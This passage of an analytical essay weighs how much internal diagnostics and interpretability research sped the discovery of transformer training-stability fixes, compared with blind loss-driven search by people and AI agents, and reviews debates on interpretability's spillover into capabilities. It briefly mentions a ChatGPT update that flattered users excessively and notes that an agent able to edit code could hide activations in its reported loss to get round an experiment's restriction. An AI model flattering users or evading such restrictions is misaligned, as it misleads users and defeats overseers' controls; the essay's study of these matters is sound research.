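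This search could not have found QK normalization, because it rearranged whole blocks, including attention, without changing what was inside them. A second search by So's group, published in 2021 as *Primer*, altered programs made of basic mathematical operations and scored them on language modelling. It was able to produce QK normalization, which Henry and colleagues had already published by then. But the two changes *Primer* singled out were squaring the output of the activation function in the feed-forward layers and adding a small convolution after the queries, keys and values.

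Neither search measured activations, so both are clear cases of blind search, and neither produced any of the four fixes. This is weaker evidence against blind search than it seems, because both programs scored small models that mostly trained without trouble. A variant that diverged got a bad score, and the program discarded it without trying to stabilize it. In the small-scale experiments of Wortsman and colleagues, QK normalization helped only at learning rates where the unmodified model failed, so a search that avoids failures is unlikely to select it. Both programs also changed only the network, not the training objective, so they could not have found the z-loss.

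### The NanoGPT speedrun

In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, contributors submit code that trains a small language model to a fixed loss on eight GPUs, and the fastest code holds the record. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records, reducing the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, classified these records.

QK normalization was among the techniques in the early speedrun records, most of which contributors imported or adapted from existing research, according to METR. Soft-capping of the output logits followed, copied from Gemma 2. Only one of the first 20 records rested on an idea invented for the speedrun, the Muon optimizer. A later record lowered the soft cap from 30 to 15, which METR rates as a shallow change. Contributors could find the better value by measuring only training time and loss, without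 knowing what the logits were doing.

The speedrun therefore confirms that people can use the loss to tell that these components help, and to tune them, even in a model of 124 million parameters. It is weak evidence on whether people could have thought of the components, because they were already standard by 2024. The record also omits failed attempts, as METR points out, so nobody can tell from it how many candidates people tried for each success.

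Contributors also looked inside their models, although the competition scored only the loss and the time. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* is by a hobbyist who had been studying language models for about six months and came up with most of the changes it describes. Some of the advice in it amounts to blind search. The hobbyist writes that the best way to find a good idea is to test 20 bad ones first, because trying to predict the result wastes effort. But the hobbyist also recommends working backwards from the data. One improvement to the attention layers came from studying how the model predicted an odd web address perfectly the second time it appeared.

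Two other changes on the list started from known facts about attention heads:

- **A sparse attention gate.** To let a head do nothing, the author put a sigmoid gate on its output, computed from only 12 of the token's activations. This is nearly the gate that Bondarenko and colleagues had derived from their outliers, and it greatly reduced the attention that went to the first token.
- **The smear module.** Several heads in a transformer often end up attending only to the previous token, which is a wasteful use of attention. The smear module instead adds a little of the previous token's activations directly, about 7% on average.

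The author roughly estimates that the gate saved half a second and the smear module a second and a half, in a run that took about two and a half minutes. The gate made a clear difference to perplexity in the Qwen team's 15-billion-parameter models, but here it cut the run time by only about 0.3%. A blind searcher working only at this scale could easily have dismissed that gain as noise.

### Karpathy's autoresearch and the missing scale

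In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy handed this kind of work to an AI agent. In his program, autoresearch, the agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the edit only if the loss improves. According to Fortune (2026), the agent ran for two days, tried 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Latent Space's *Autoresearch* (2026) reports that on a larger model, with 24 layers instead of 12, the improvements cut the time to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or 11%.

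About 3% of the experiments produced an improvement that Karpathy kept, compared with roughly 10% of the published modifications in the earlier surveys. A low success rate matters less when each test is cheap. *nanochat*, the project whose code autoresearch simplifies, prices an eight-GPU machine at about $24 an hour, so two days on one would cost around $1,150.

One of the 20 improvements concerned QK normalization. A summary of Karpathy's interview for the *No Priors Podcast* (2026) lists the agent's main findings. The first is that the normalized queries and keys had no multiplier, which left attention too diffuse. Without a multiplier, the scores stay too close together for a head to concentrate on a few tokens. Henry and colleagues had found in 2020 that this scale matters. Karpathy had left the multiplier out by mistake, and the agent added it.

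Search on the loss succeeded here. The agent repaired a fault inside the attention layer, and it only needed to see that the loss went down. In his notes on *nanochat*, Karpathy recommends judging changes by validation loss, a benchmark score and training speed, none of which involves activations. The remark about diffuse attention is more likely an explanation that came with the fix than a measurement, since anyone who knows the formula would expect a missing multiplier to make attention diffuse.

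However, QK normalization was in the code from the beginning, along with many other ideas Karpathy had borrowed from the speedrun, so the agent did not have to come up with it. Most of the other findings were settings too, such as Adam's averaging constants, the weight decay schedule and the initialization.

In *Scaling Karpathy's Autoresearch*, a Hacker News discussion from March 2026, one commenter suggested that autoresearch mostly reinvents the tuning of settings. Karpathy replied that the agent can change any part of the code and learns from each result, but that it tends towards tuning without more specific instructions. He had considered calling the project "autotune". Another commenter objected that an ordinary program for tuning settings would have found most of the changes much faster.

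Karpathy's example of something better than tuning is the second round, which cut the time from 1.80 hours to 1.65. He told the agent to look for inspiration in the code of the NanoGPT speedrun. One of the architecture changes that helped was the smear gate. An observation about what attention heads do had led a hobbyist to this component, but the agent selected it on the loss alone, so anyone who saw only the agent's log would take it for a blind discovery.

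The New Guard describes a hobbyist's autoresearch run, on a single consumer graphics card, that tested removing QK normalization rather than adding it. The removal was "catastrophic" within the five minutes allowed, a larger effect than Tao and colleagues measured in any of their stable models. The difference may come from the learning rate, because the rest of the recipe had been tuned with normalization in place. A model's dependence on QK normalization after such tuning doesn't show that an ordinary model would improve if it were added. Still, the run suggests that an agent can discover within minutes that QK normalization matters if it is already in the code.

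The developers of a cloud-computing tool gave an autoresearch agent 16 GPUs instead of one. A commenter in the Hacker News thread calculated from their figures that the agent reached the same result in an eighth of the time, using twice the compute. A laboratory in a hurry would accept that trade. Another commenter warned that a change that speeds up the first five minutes of training may leave the model worse off later. The danger is greater when searching for stability fixes, because late failures such as output-logit drift never appear in a five-minute run.

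### Ten thousand runs with the architecture fixed

A larger search followed in May. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how two coding agents, based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, worked for two weeks on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of time. The agents made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 GPU-hours. The Claude agent reached the target loss in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry.

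The rules fixed the architecture, so the agents could not have proposed QK normalization or a gate. The search does show where their ideas came from. In one phase, the researchers accepted only ideas that passed a novelty check, and neither agent improved on the baseline. The record-setting version combined methods that people had published in the speedrun's public repository. At one point the Claude agent stopped working, and it learned of one of the most useful methods only because it read the latest submissions after the researchers restarted it.

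The agents' habits would matter in a search for stability fixes. They did not always retune the learning rate before testing a new optimizer, and the researchers suspect that this led the agents to reject some promising candidates. The GPT-based agent also stopped some runs before the learning rate had come down, although much of the improvement in loss appears during that decrease.

The agents also kept adding components and rarely tried removing one. The researchers told them to remove components one at a time, and these tests took about 5% of all runs. In the most thorough round, this improved the Claude agent's result by about 20 steps, a third of its final lead over the human record. Without this pruning, a blind search can find a recipe that works but leave unclear which parts are needed.

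An agent can look at more than the loss. The agent in *Reactive Optimizers* traced gradient spikes to a single module. In the speedrun, an agent called Station discovered that the compiled code had not been applying one of the settings for months, a bug that people had missed, according to METR. The change in loss from one record to the next would not have revealed it.

### How well agents choose experiments

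The compute a blind search needs depends on how many candidates it has to test, so an agent that chooses its experiments well reduces it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill directly on eight research tasks, such as choosing training data or pre-training a language model. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent did the programming so that coding skill wouldn't affect the score. Each attempt had 40 hours on one GPU.

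For comparison, they recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and took the best attempt on each task. They measured how much compute a model needed to match the expert's score, or the expert to match the model's. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Among leading models, efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If the advantage carried over to stability fixes, a search that took an expert twenty runs would take the model about nine.

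Part of the advantage may come from predicting results in advance, which lets an agent skip runs it expects to fail. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models closed about half the gap between the accuracy of a naive guess (that the next score will equal the last one) and the limit set by random variation between runs.

None of the 540 final submissions by models contained a component that was new to the literature. The human experts did not invent anything either. They combined known components in 72% of their submissions, tuned a known recipe in 20%, and changed a component's structure in 8%.

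A failure to invent counts less against an automated searcher here than it would in most research, because the formulas for QK normalization, the z-loss, soft-capping and gated attention all existed before anyone used them to stabilize large language models. The missing step was to try them on a failing run. Current agents are good at recombining published methods, and they can keep working through a long list. A modern agent with access to the literature of 2021 might therefore have found QK normalization sooner than people did. This is a guess, because no experiment has tested an agent with only that literature, and a model trained on later papers would already have the answer in its training data.

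TasteVal doesn't show how much of the models' skill depended on internal measurements. The tested model read whatever the coding agent logged during training, and the published set-up doesn't separate losses from other numbers. The benchmark does suggest that a clear score helps. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring function and the validation data on four tasks, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts, although with so few tasks the drop could be chance. A diverging loss is a very clear score, much clearer than a spike that may or may not return in three weeks.

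The models were weakest at judging whether a result was real. The best human experts measured the variation between identical runs in their first experiment and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. In a search for stability fixes where a third of unmodified runs fail, an agent that accepts a change after a single successful run would accept a useless one two times out of three.

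## Estimating the time that diagnostics saved

Nobody has searched blindly for any of these fixes under the conditions in which people found them, so we can only estimate the time that diagnostics saved. The table gives a range for the delay avoided, which is the time blind search would have taken minus the time the fix took. The last two columns are our own estimates. The dates for common use are also rough, because they depend on when the fix appeared in several developers' published recipes. QK-Clip has its own row because it depends so heavily on a measurement.

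| Fix | Component first existed | Failure diagnosed | Use became common | Shortest route without internals | Delay avoided, low (months) | Delay avoided, high (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QK normalization | October 2020 | November 2021 from attention maps, February 2023 from attention logits | About 2025 | Sweep over places to normalize, on a failing model | 0 | 12 |
| z-loss | 2014 | 2022 | About 2024 | Reasoning about number formats, then long test runs | 0 | 6 |
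| Soft-capping | 2016 | 2023, for attention logits | Limited use from 2024 | Sweep over ways to limit scores | 0 | 3 |
| Gated attention | 2021 | June 2023 | From late 2025 | The sweep published in May 2025 | 0 | 3 |
| QK-Clip | July 2025 | July 2025 | A few models so far | Lower learning rates for queries and keys, or QK normalization adapted to MLA | 1 | 11 |

### Where the ranges come from

The low estimate for QK normalization is zero because the failure at 8 billion parameters came early and normalization was an obvious thing to try. The high estimate is 12 months. Between November 2021 and March 2023, three companies published four workable remedies for oversized attention scores, about one every four months: Microsoft's cosine attention, Google's z-loss on attention logits, Google's QK normalization and Apple's constraint on the weights. Only the z-loss seems to have come from people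 who had not first looked at attention. If the other three would never have been found without looking, the average wait would have been 16 months instead of four. This estimate is probably too high, since the same teams would have tried something else.

Comparing divergences and losses across a sweep was enough to select the router version of the z-loss, so diagnostics may have saved no time there. But output logits drift slowly, and a blind team might learn of the problem only when the loss rose late in a full-length run. The upper estimate of six months allows for two wasted runs of about three months each. The range for soft-capping is smaller because a team without it could have used QK normalization and lost very little.

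A sweep scored on perplexity and benchmarks showed that gated attention helps large models, so diagnostics may have saved no time there either. The high figure of three months is there because earlier work on attention sinks may have helped the Qwen team decide where to put its gates. QK-Clip is the only fix with a low figure above zero, because a team without diagnostics could have gone back to Adam or given up MLA but would have needed at least one more trial run. Its high figure is the 11 months that passed before researchers published the algebra that makes QK normalization work with MLA.

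These ranges compare actual history with blind search. The savings are smaller when compared with routine monitoring, which can include the largest attention logits. We estimate those savings at 0 to 3 months for QK normalization and gated attention, and at most a month for the others.

### Two long waits

Twenty-eight months passed between the publication of QK normalization in October 2020 and its use as a cure for large-scale divergence in February 2023. One reading is that a published component does little good until somebody connects it with a problem, and that researchers made the connection by measuring attention logits. Henry and colleagues had given developers of large models little reason to make it themselves, because their results suggested that the method compensated for weak training recipes. Their biggest gain, from 19.4 to 24.3 BLEU, came in a basic teaching implementation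 of the transformer, and the gains in well-tuned models were much smaller.

A rival explanation is that hardly anyone needed a fix. Dehghani and colleagues met the failure in a model twice the size of any earlier image transformer of its type. An earlier case supports this explanation. In *Swin Transformer V2*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2021) described nearly the same fix only 13 months after the original was published, because they already had a failing model. Their original design could not complete training at 658 million parameters, but the revised one could.

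That case is harder to interpret because Liu and colleagues changed two things at once. Besides adding cosine attention, they moved the normalization layers to stop activations from growing with depth. A few pixel pairs dominated attention most often after that move, so cosine attention may have been repairing a side effect of it. Cosine attention also raised accuracy by 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points in three smaller models that trained normally, so someone sweeping blindly for accuracy might have chosen it anyway.

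The failure also occurred in smaller models. In *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023) took a well-tuned recipe for a standard image transformer and tried eight combinations of learning rate, batch size and warm-up. Seven diverged, but all eight converged with their remedy. Other teams could have seen such failures on small models before 2023, but they could easily avoid them by going back to the one combination that worked. Many probably did, and so had no failing run to fix.

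Gated attention, by contrast, was slow to be adopted despite an early diagnosis. Bondarenko and colleagues derived a gate from their diagnosis in June 2023, but it was 23 months before Qiu and colleagues showed, in May 2025, that a gate lowers the pretraining loss of large models. The diagnosis was public throughout, and later experiments supported its main idea. This suggests that a diagnosis may not lead to adoption until somebody shows a benefit that developers care about.

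But developers also had a reason to ignore the gate, based on the published numbers. When perplexity is converted to loss, the gate lowered the loss by 0.018 at 125 million parameters and 0.014 at 350 million, but raised it by 0.007 at 1.3 billion. The training settings differed between sizes, but a developer who extended the trend would have expected the gate to harm a 15-billion-parameter model, where it lowered the loss by 0.045. Bondarenko and colleagues expected the gate to suppress outliers in larger models too, but made no such prediction about the loss.

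On this reading, the lack of a test at scale had held back the gate, and developers adopted it fairly quickly once there was such a test. *TokenGate* (2026) reports that even the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 has the gate in every full-attention layer.

Both intervals ended when a team with a large model had a reason to test the component, so neither can be used to estimate the time that diagnostics saved. The 28 months include a long period when few people were looking for a fix. The 23 months ended with a sweep that would have happened just as soon without the diagnosis.

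### What moves the ranges

The high figure for QK normalization follows from a simple formula. Let $g$ be the average wait for a workable remedy when teams can look inside their models, and let $r$ be how many times longer the wait is when they can't. Then

$$\text{delay avoided} = g\,(r-1)$$

If $g$ is four months and $r$ is 4, the delay is 12 months. If blind teams work half as fast as teams with diagnostics, $r$ is 2 and the delay is four months.

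The number of groups searching affects $g$. If the rate at which remedies appear is proportional to the number of groups, doubling the groups halves the wait and lowers the high figure to six months, while having a third as many raises it to 36 months. The count should include only groups that work independently, and two of the four remedies came from Google. The estimate for QK-Clip is more sensitive to the number of groups, because few teams were training very large models with both MLA and Muon in 2025.

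The value of $r$ depends on whether small models show the same instability. Wortsman and colleagues published their small-scale tests in September 2023, after all four remedies had appeared, but a blind team that already knew to raise the learning rate on a small model could have tested its candidates quickly. In the image recipe that failed in seven settings out of eight, two stable runs in randomly chosen settings would have been fairly convincing evidence that a change worked, since a useless change would survive both only about 2% of the time. With such a test, $r$ might be 2 or less. If only large models fail, $r$ could be much higher, and a value of 7 would mean a delay of two years.

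Small tests won't cover every case. *No Second Run* (2026), a report by SII and Xinxu AI on training a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, argues that when a question involves the architecture, training recipe, software and data mixture together, a small-scale study can become as expensive as the run it is meant to protect. The team used its two pilot runs to find problems rather than to predict final scores.

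The length of each experiment also changes $r$. Suppose a blind team with one machine tests twenty candidates twice each. If each run takes three days, the search takes four months. If each run takes five minutes, it takes under three and a half hours, though the team still needs as long to think of the right candidate. Runs that short are already routine. In *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026), an agent made about 100 five-minute training runs in sequence, which is a little over eight hours of training.

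### When agents run the experiments

Automated research shortens blind search by reducing the human time each test takes and by letting a searcher go through old literature for components that nobody has tried on the problem. Searching the literature suits current agents, which rarely invent methods. Of 252 solutions that agents had produced for AI research tasks, *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) counted three as novel after manual review. Such an agent would probably find QK normalization sooner than QK-Clip, which had no existing formula to copy.

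The gap won't necessarily close, because agents can read internal measurements too. In the *No Second Run* project, the agents had access to the loss and gradients of individual parts of the network, the load on each expert, and every change to the code and settings. In one pilot run, the average imbalance between experts looked normal while two layers were badly unbalanced. The agents searched more than 130 versions of the code and 106 settings, and traced the problem to a change in the load-balancing penalty and its interaction with the optimizer.

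The team resolved five problems of this kind in about a month and says that such diagnoses can take months without the system. The team bases that comparison on experience, because no second team worked on the same problems without the measurements. The fix for the unbalanced layers also changed several settings at once, so its success doesn't confirm the diagnosis.

The early warning in the main run is also uncertain. Imbalance in one layer began to rise sharply at about 2.2 trillion tokens, before benchmark scores flattened at about 6 trillion. But the team also fine-tuned checkpoints from 4.1 to 7 trillion tokens, and scores after fine-tuning still rose by 1.49 points. The model was still improving in a way the ordinary benchmarks didn't show, so the rise in imbalance may not have predicted a real stall.

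If automation speeds up both routes equally, $r$ stays the same and the saving shrinks with $g$. A tenfold speed-up would turn 12 months into about five weeks. The blind route speeds up less when the failure appears only in a run too expensive to repeat, because agents can read a log faster but can't rerun three months of training. For such failures, $r$ could grow even as research overall gets faster.

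### An experiment that would measure the gain

A direct test would give two groups of agents the same failing model and compute, but let only one group see internal measurements. The closest published study seems to be an ablation in *ATTUNE* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes an agent that speeds up training by changing settings such as how work is divided among processors. One version of the agent saw only each run's score and whether the run had succeeded, without the logs or the profiles that show where the time goes. Each version had five attempts on each of two models, with the same budget of processor hours.

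On the first model, the full agent raised training speed by 88.0% on average and the restricted one by 73.4%. On the second, the gains were 49.4% and 47.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.24 and 0.14). Removing the agent's written guidance, which included lessons from earlier projects, reduced the gains more on both models, and those differences were significant. The results suggest that a capable agent can do well from scores alone when it knows the field. They are weak evidence about instability, because the withheld measurements concerned processor time and memory, and speed can be scored within minutes.

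The study also shows why the group denied the measurements should consist of capable agents rather than a random search. On another model, the full agent gained 33.9%, while random search and two kinds of Bayesian optimization gained at most 7.8%. That difference combines the value of the measurements with the value of reasoning and background knowledge.

For training stability, the hardest requirement to meet is finding a failure that the agents have not read about. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) offers a partial template. It gave agents the question and set-up of a recent paper and withheld the findings, though the model may still have seen the paper in training. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) found no strong sign of such contamination in its own rediscovery tasks, but cautions that its samples were small and that publication dates do not reliably show what a model has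 read.

Testing with a new failure would be safer. Zhai and colleagues made training unstable on demand by suddenly multiplying the attention scores by ten during warm-up. An experimenter could similarly introduce a less familiar fault in an unusual layer or number format, check that at least one simple remedy exists, and discard the task if a model can name the remedy from the description alone.

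Telling the denied group not to look at internal diagnostics would not be enough. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), 57.9% of the shell commands that could be analysed in a normal run went to files about past trials, and the experimenters had to block access to those files when they tested agents without that information. To withhold diagnostics, a separate program would have to run the training and return only the loss on fixed text, since an agent that can edit the code could otherwise print activations or hide them in the reported loss. The agents' code could still use internal values, as QK-Clip does, as long as the agents never saw them.

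The group denied internal diagnostics could still learn about causes from its own experiments. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends using ablations to map each visible symptom to the missing component. The experiment should allow such ablations, because a blind team in the real world could run them too.

The main outcome would be how much compute each group used before finding a fix that also worked with new random seeds and on a larger model. Dividing the compute used by the group without internal diagnostics by that used by the group with them would estimate $r$ in compute, and doing the same with recorded hours would estimate it in time. A third group, given only gradient sizes and the largest logits, would separate the value of routine monitoring from that of deeper inspection.

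Five attempts per group would probably be too few. If attempts within a group typically differ by a factor of two, and internal measurements halve the compute needed, the earlier sample-size formula gives about 16 attempts per group. With forty runs per attempt on a 540-million-parameter model, two groups would use less than 2% of the compute of one 32-billion-parameter training run. The experiment should include at least one early failure and one late failure that builds up unseen for most of a run. We expect $r$ to be close to 1 for the early failure and clearly higher for the late one.

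## What this implies for interpretability's contribution to capabilities

Many researchers study the inside of AI models for the sake of safety, and some of them worry about capability spillover, meaning that their findings also help make AI more capable. Interpretability research saved at most about three months on any of the training fixes, compared with the routine monitoring that teams would have done anyway. All inspection together, including that monitoring, saved up to a year. The spillover seems larger when interpretability research is credited with the monitoring too, because engineers looked inside failing networks, fixes followed, and larger models trained successfully.

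Finding a fix three months later would also have delayed AI progress by less than three months, because teams often had workarounds. Without QK normalization, a team could often have trained at a lower learning rate, and PaLM's developers got past their loss spikes by restarting training. The delay would have mattered more for Google's 8-billion-parameter image model, because its instability had to be fixed before Google could train a larger one.

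### Whether any fix needed a published interpretability result

| Fix | What led people to use it for stability | Published interpretability result needed? |
|---|---|---|
| QK normalization | Attention maps and attention logits from the teams' own models | No |
| z-loss | Reasoning about number formats, then a sweep | No |
| Soft-capping | A formula from reinforcement learning, later compared in sweeps | No |
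| Gated attention | A sweep scored on perplexity and benchmarks | Probably not |
| QK-Clip | The largest attention logit in each head | No |

Gated attention is the case where interpretability's contribution is uncertain. Bondarenko and colleagues derived their gate from an explanation of what an attention head was doing, which is close to interpretability research. But developers of large models adopted the gate after the Qwen team's sweep, which may not have depended on that explanation.

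No stability fix depended on knowledge of learned features or circuits. The closest case is the smear module from the NanoGPT speedrun, which came from an observation about attention heads but was unrelated to stability.

These answers depend on classifying the logging of the largest attention logit as monitoring rather than interpretability. If it counts as interpretability, the contribution grows to as much as a year for QK normalization, and QK-Clip could not exist without interpretability. But the people who logged those numbers were mostly engineers trying to train bigger models, and a safety researcher's decision not to publish a paper on learned features doesn't affect what they log. The wider definition therefore raises the total contribution of "interpretability" a good deal but hardly changes the spillover from safety research.

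The baseline also has a weakness, because engineers may have learned from published interpretability work to look at attention maps. If so, some of what looks like routine monitoring is spillover from that work. A long argument on LessWrong and related forums centres on this possibility.

### The dispute over past spillover

*A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, a LessWrong post, compares interpretability to the American space programme. Landing a rocket at a chosen spot on the Moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city, but the scientists could tell themselves they were working on the Moon landing. The post argues that AI companies could similarly use interpretability to notice inefficiencies inside their models and evaluate improvements. In a later review, its author still mostly agreed that interpretability has strong potential to boost capabilities.

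A commenter under the post objected that nobody had yet used interpretability to make a major counterfactual contribution to capabilities. The commenter wrote that papers introducing a technique are poor evidence that the technique is any good, and explained the field's popularity more simply, saying that researchers can make progress on well-defined projects with quick feedback.

Someone else replied that the influence is real but diffuse. Chris Olah, one of the field's founders, has shaped how many people think about neural networks, much as a good linear algebra textbook influences its readers without leading to a discovery anyone can name. The sceptic doubted even this and asked for an example, because the most important intuitions seemed to come from elsewhere.

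Two people in another thread discussed a hypothetical survey that would ask good machine-learning engineers what others should read to become better at the job. They argued over whether any of Olah's interpretability pieces would be among the ten most mentioned. One put the chance at about 20%. The other wanted to bet at two to one but not at even odds, which suggests an estimate between a third and a half, so they were closer than their arguments made them seem. The survey would not have settled how much interpretability adds to capabilities, since an engineer who learned something from Olah might otherwise have learned it from someone else.

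A more specific argument divides researchers into theorists and experimenters. The theorists explain why the current best models work. The experimenters use these explanations to rule out some designs, then search the rest by trial and error. The result is a better understanding of today's models and a new generation of stronger models that nobody understands yet.

Such an explanation reduces the number of candidates a sweep has to test. Halving the list saves almost no compute when the failure occurs often in a small model, but a great deal when it appears only late in a large run. An explanation can also lead developers to drop candidates they should have kept, as the Kimi developers did with QK normalization because of their belief about multi-head latent attention.

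One commenter, who denied the contribution most flatly, thought that interpretability had produced almost no spillover into capabilities and asked for a single example of a substantial state-of-the-art advance that it had decisively influenced. The commenter thought researchers should settle such questions by applying a safety method to a model and measuring whether it improved a safety score, general benchmark scores or both. This test is sensible for methods that change a model, but it would miss a paper that influences capabilities only by giving someone else an idea.

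In 2019, Olah expected the benefits of interpretability to come before its spillover into capabilities. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019) summarized his position, and Olah added in a comment that designing models from an understanding of them was far from competitive with ordinary machine learning and automated architecture search. He would have been more cautious if interpretability had already seemed to be speeding up capabilities. His best candidate for a capability success was a study of checkerboard artifacts, grid-like patterns in the output of image generators. He thought even that study succeeded less by improving a benchmark score than by getting models to do what people intended.

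### Induction heads and H3

The example people cite most often against the sceptics is H3 (Hungry Hungry Hippos), a language-model architecture from December 2022. It replaces most or all of the attention layers with state space models, which carry a running summary of the text forward instead of comparing every pair of tokens. Doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation needed for attention scores, but only slightly more than doubles the computation in H3's layers.

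The interpretability research behind it was about induction heads, which Anthropic had described earlier that year. Suppose a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later reaches "Ada" again. A head in an early layer has already marked each token with the one before it, so "Lovelace" is marked with "Ada". An induction head in a later layer attends to a token with that mark and raises the probability that "Lovelace" comes next.

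*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post on the episode, quotes the H3 paper's acknowledgement that Anthropic's construction inspired its sketch of how a two-layer attention model could solve associative recall. In an associative-recall puzzle, a model reads pairs such as "A 3, B 7" and must answer "3" when it next sees "A". The paper on Hyena, a successor to H3, also thanks interpretability researchers for inspiration. According to Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, two safety researchers, the teams behind two capability papers confirmed that the induction-head research was a core motivation, so its influence went beyond a polite citation.

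Interpretability gave the designers a test, among other things. The Hyena team described its design as informed by "evaluation on mechanistic interpretability benchmarks". Once designers know that recall matters, they can rank candidate architectures by their scores on small puzzles, without looking inside them. Interpretability can therefore contribute to capabilities by reducing the compute that blind search needs, much as the learning-rate test did for stability fixes.

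It is less clear whether the designers needed induction heads for this. In 2014, researchers at DeepMind had already used associative recall to test a neural network with an external memory. The work on state space models also had an independent origin in HiPPO, a method for summarizing a sequence with polynomials that gave H3 its name. Without Anthropic's paper, people working on alternatives to attention would still have seen that their models were worse at language, and poor recall would have been an obvious possible cause.

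It is also unclear whether H3 itself mattered. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* describes this type of architecture as unlikely to become the state of the art. Chan replied that, as far as he knew, none of the advances credited to interpretability had contributed to state-of-the-art models. He cited the "bitter lesson", that general methods with more compute tend to beat hand-built structure. Another participant asked for exceptions, and the answers included residual connections, position encodings and layer normalization. QK normalization and gated attention now belong on that list too.

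Chan's reply may understate H3's later influence. Mamba, a better-known state space architecture from 2023, adapted part of H3's design, and Tri Dao worked on both. AI21's Jamba, released in 2024, combined Mamba layers with attention. But the credit induction-head research deserves for this later work depends on how much sooner it made H3 arrive and how much H3 contributed to what followed, and both could be small. H3 is therefore good evidence that spillover happens, but only weak evidence of a large effect.

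### Whether to publish

Hobbhahn and Chan wrote in 2023 about whether to publish interpretability research, partly because of concern about H3 on social media. They described three ways interpretability could advance capabilities. A finding could improve a model directly, it could motivate someone else's capability research, or interpretability tools could help developers test changes faster. They knew of no case in which trying to make a network more interpretable had also made it more capable. The papers inspired by induction heads are examples of interpretability findings motivating capability research.

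They doubted that one rule could cover the whole field, so they proposed publishing low-risk work widely, such as another circuit in a known model, and showing work with high capability potential to a few trusted people first. They thought foundational insights were riskier than tools for detecting what a model represents, because an insight can change how people design or train models. They also expected a small number of findings to account for most of the effect, so a run of harmless publications would be little evidence that the next one was safe, and a publication is practically impossible to take back.

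In replies to *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, one participant argued that public findings will mostly help capabilities, because more people work on capabilities than on alignment and capability problems are easier. They recommended studying models' values instead of their general mechanisms, and thought that solving superposition, in which networks use overlapping patterns to represent more features than they have neurons, might do harm on balance. Another participant thought that interpretability was still reasonably far from being dangerous, that barriers to sharing would damage a young field, and that drawing people away from capability research into interpretability would be a gain.

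A good objection to the claim that easier problems benefit more is that a problem may be easy because it has many solutions, in which case one more adds little. A single workable approach to a hard problem could be worth a lot if nobody has one yet. Training stability is a good example, because several remedies could restrain attention scores and no single finding was worth very much. But the objection is not evidence that interpretability has produced comparable benefits for alignment, and the participant who made the original claim pointed out that those benefits have also been few.

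The history of these fixes suggests that secrecy among interpretability researchers would have delayed the fixes very little. QK normalization and the Qualcomm gate had each been public for about two years before anyone showed a benefit in a large model. The organizations that showed it were building large models themselves, and a publication norm among safety researchers would not have bound them.

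There is also an argument for accepting some spillover. In the discussion of his summary, evhub wrote that transparency research could open routes to advanced AI that are easier to align. Even if such a route is shorter, developers in a hurry would be taking a safer one. Another participant suggested that partial understanding might be enough to build a general intelligence but not to make it safe. The training fixes are not evidence for either view, because they made large models easier to train and were not meant to make a model's goals or reasoning easier to inspect.

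### Internal measurements that guide training

Measurements of activations already guide some training runs without a person reading them. For example, QK-Clip and the controller that Xie and colleagues built react only to the size of the attention logits, and neither requires knowing what an attention head does.

The gate in Qwen3.8-Next has the same formula as the one from the Qwen team's study of outliers. If such studies count as interpretability, this is probably a better example of spillover than H3, because the result was used directly in the design of a 125-billion-parameter model. But ablations led to the same gate, so the study may have saved only a few experiments.

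Some companies want much more than this. *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025), by Eric Ho of Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, describes a future of "intentional design". Developers would control training more finely, edit particular mechanisms, and distil a large model into a smaller one that keeps only the wanted behaviour. They would also watch how a training method changes a model from step to step, instead of testing only the finished model, and use what they learn to find better methods for training and efficiency. Goodfire has a commercial interest in this forecast, and the essay shows that better training is one of the company's stated goals, not that it has already achieved these gains.

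Ho's main example is an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively. Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had a vague impression that something was off. Goodfire suggests that interpretability tools might have traced that impression to a specific change inside the model. Blind search has a clear score to work with when a training run diverges, but flattery can look like success if users reward it. Internal measurements should be more useful where no trustworthy score exists, so the small gains estimated for stability fixes may not carry over to such problems. A fix for flattery would improve safety and make the product more valuable, so the spillover is hard to separate from the purpose of the research.

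### How far four fixes can be generalized

QK normalization, the z-loss, soft-capping and gated attention are a poor sample of AI research because they were chosen only for having succeeded. The sample could overstate interpretability's contribution, since it omits diagnoses that led nowhere, or understate it, since blind search has unusually good conditions in stability research, where failures are visible and the formulas already existed. Interpretability may have helped more in other areas, such as choosing training data or training models to reason, and the history of these fixes would not show it.

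Four cases are also very few. If a quarter of all important training improvements had needed a published interpretability result, a random sample of four would still contain none of them 32% of the time, since $(3/4)^4 \approx 0.32$. If half had needed one, the chance would be 6%. So even if these four had been a random sample, they would be reasonable evidence against a very large contribution but almost no evidence against a moderate one.

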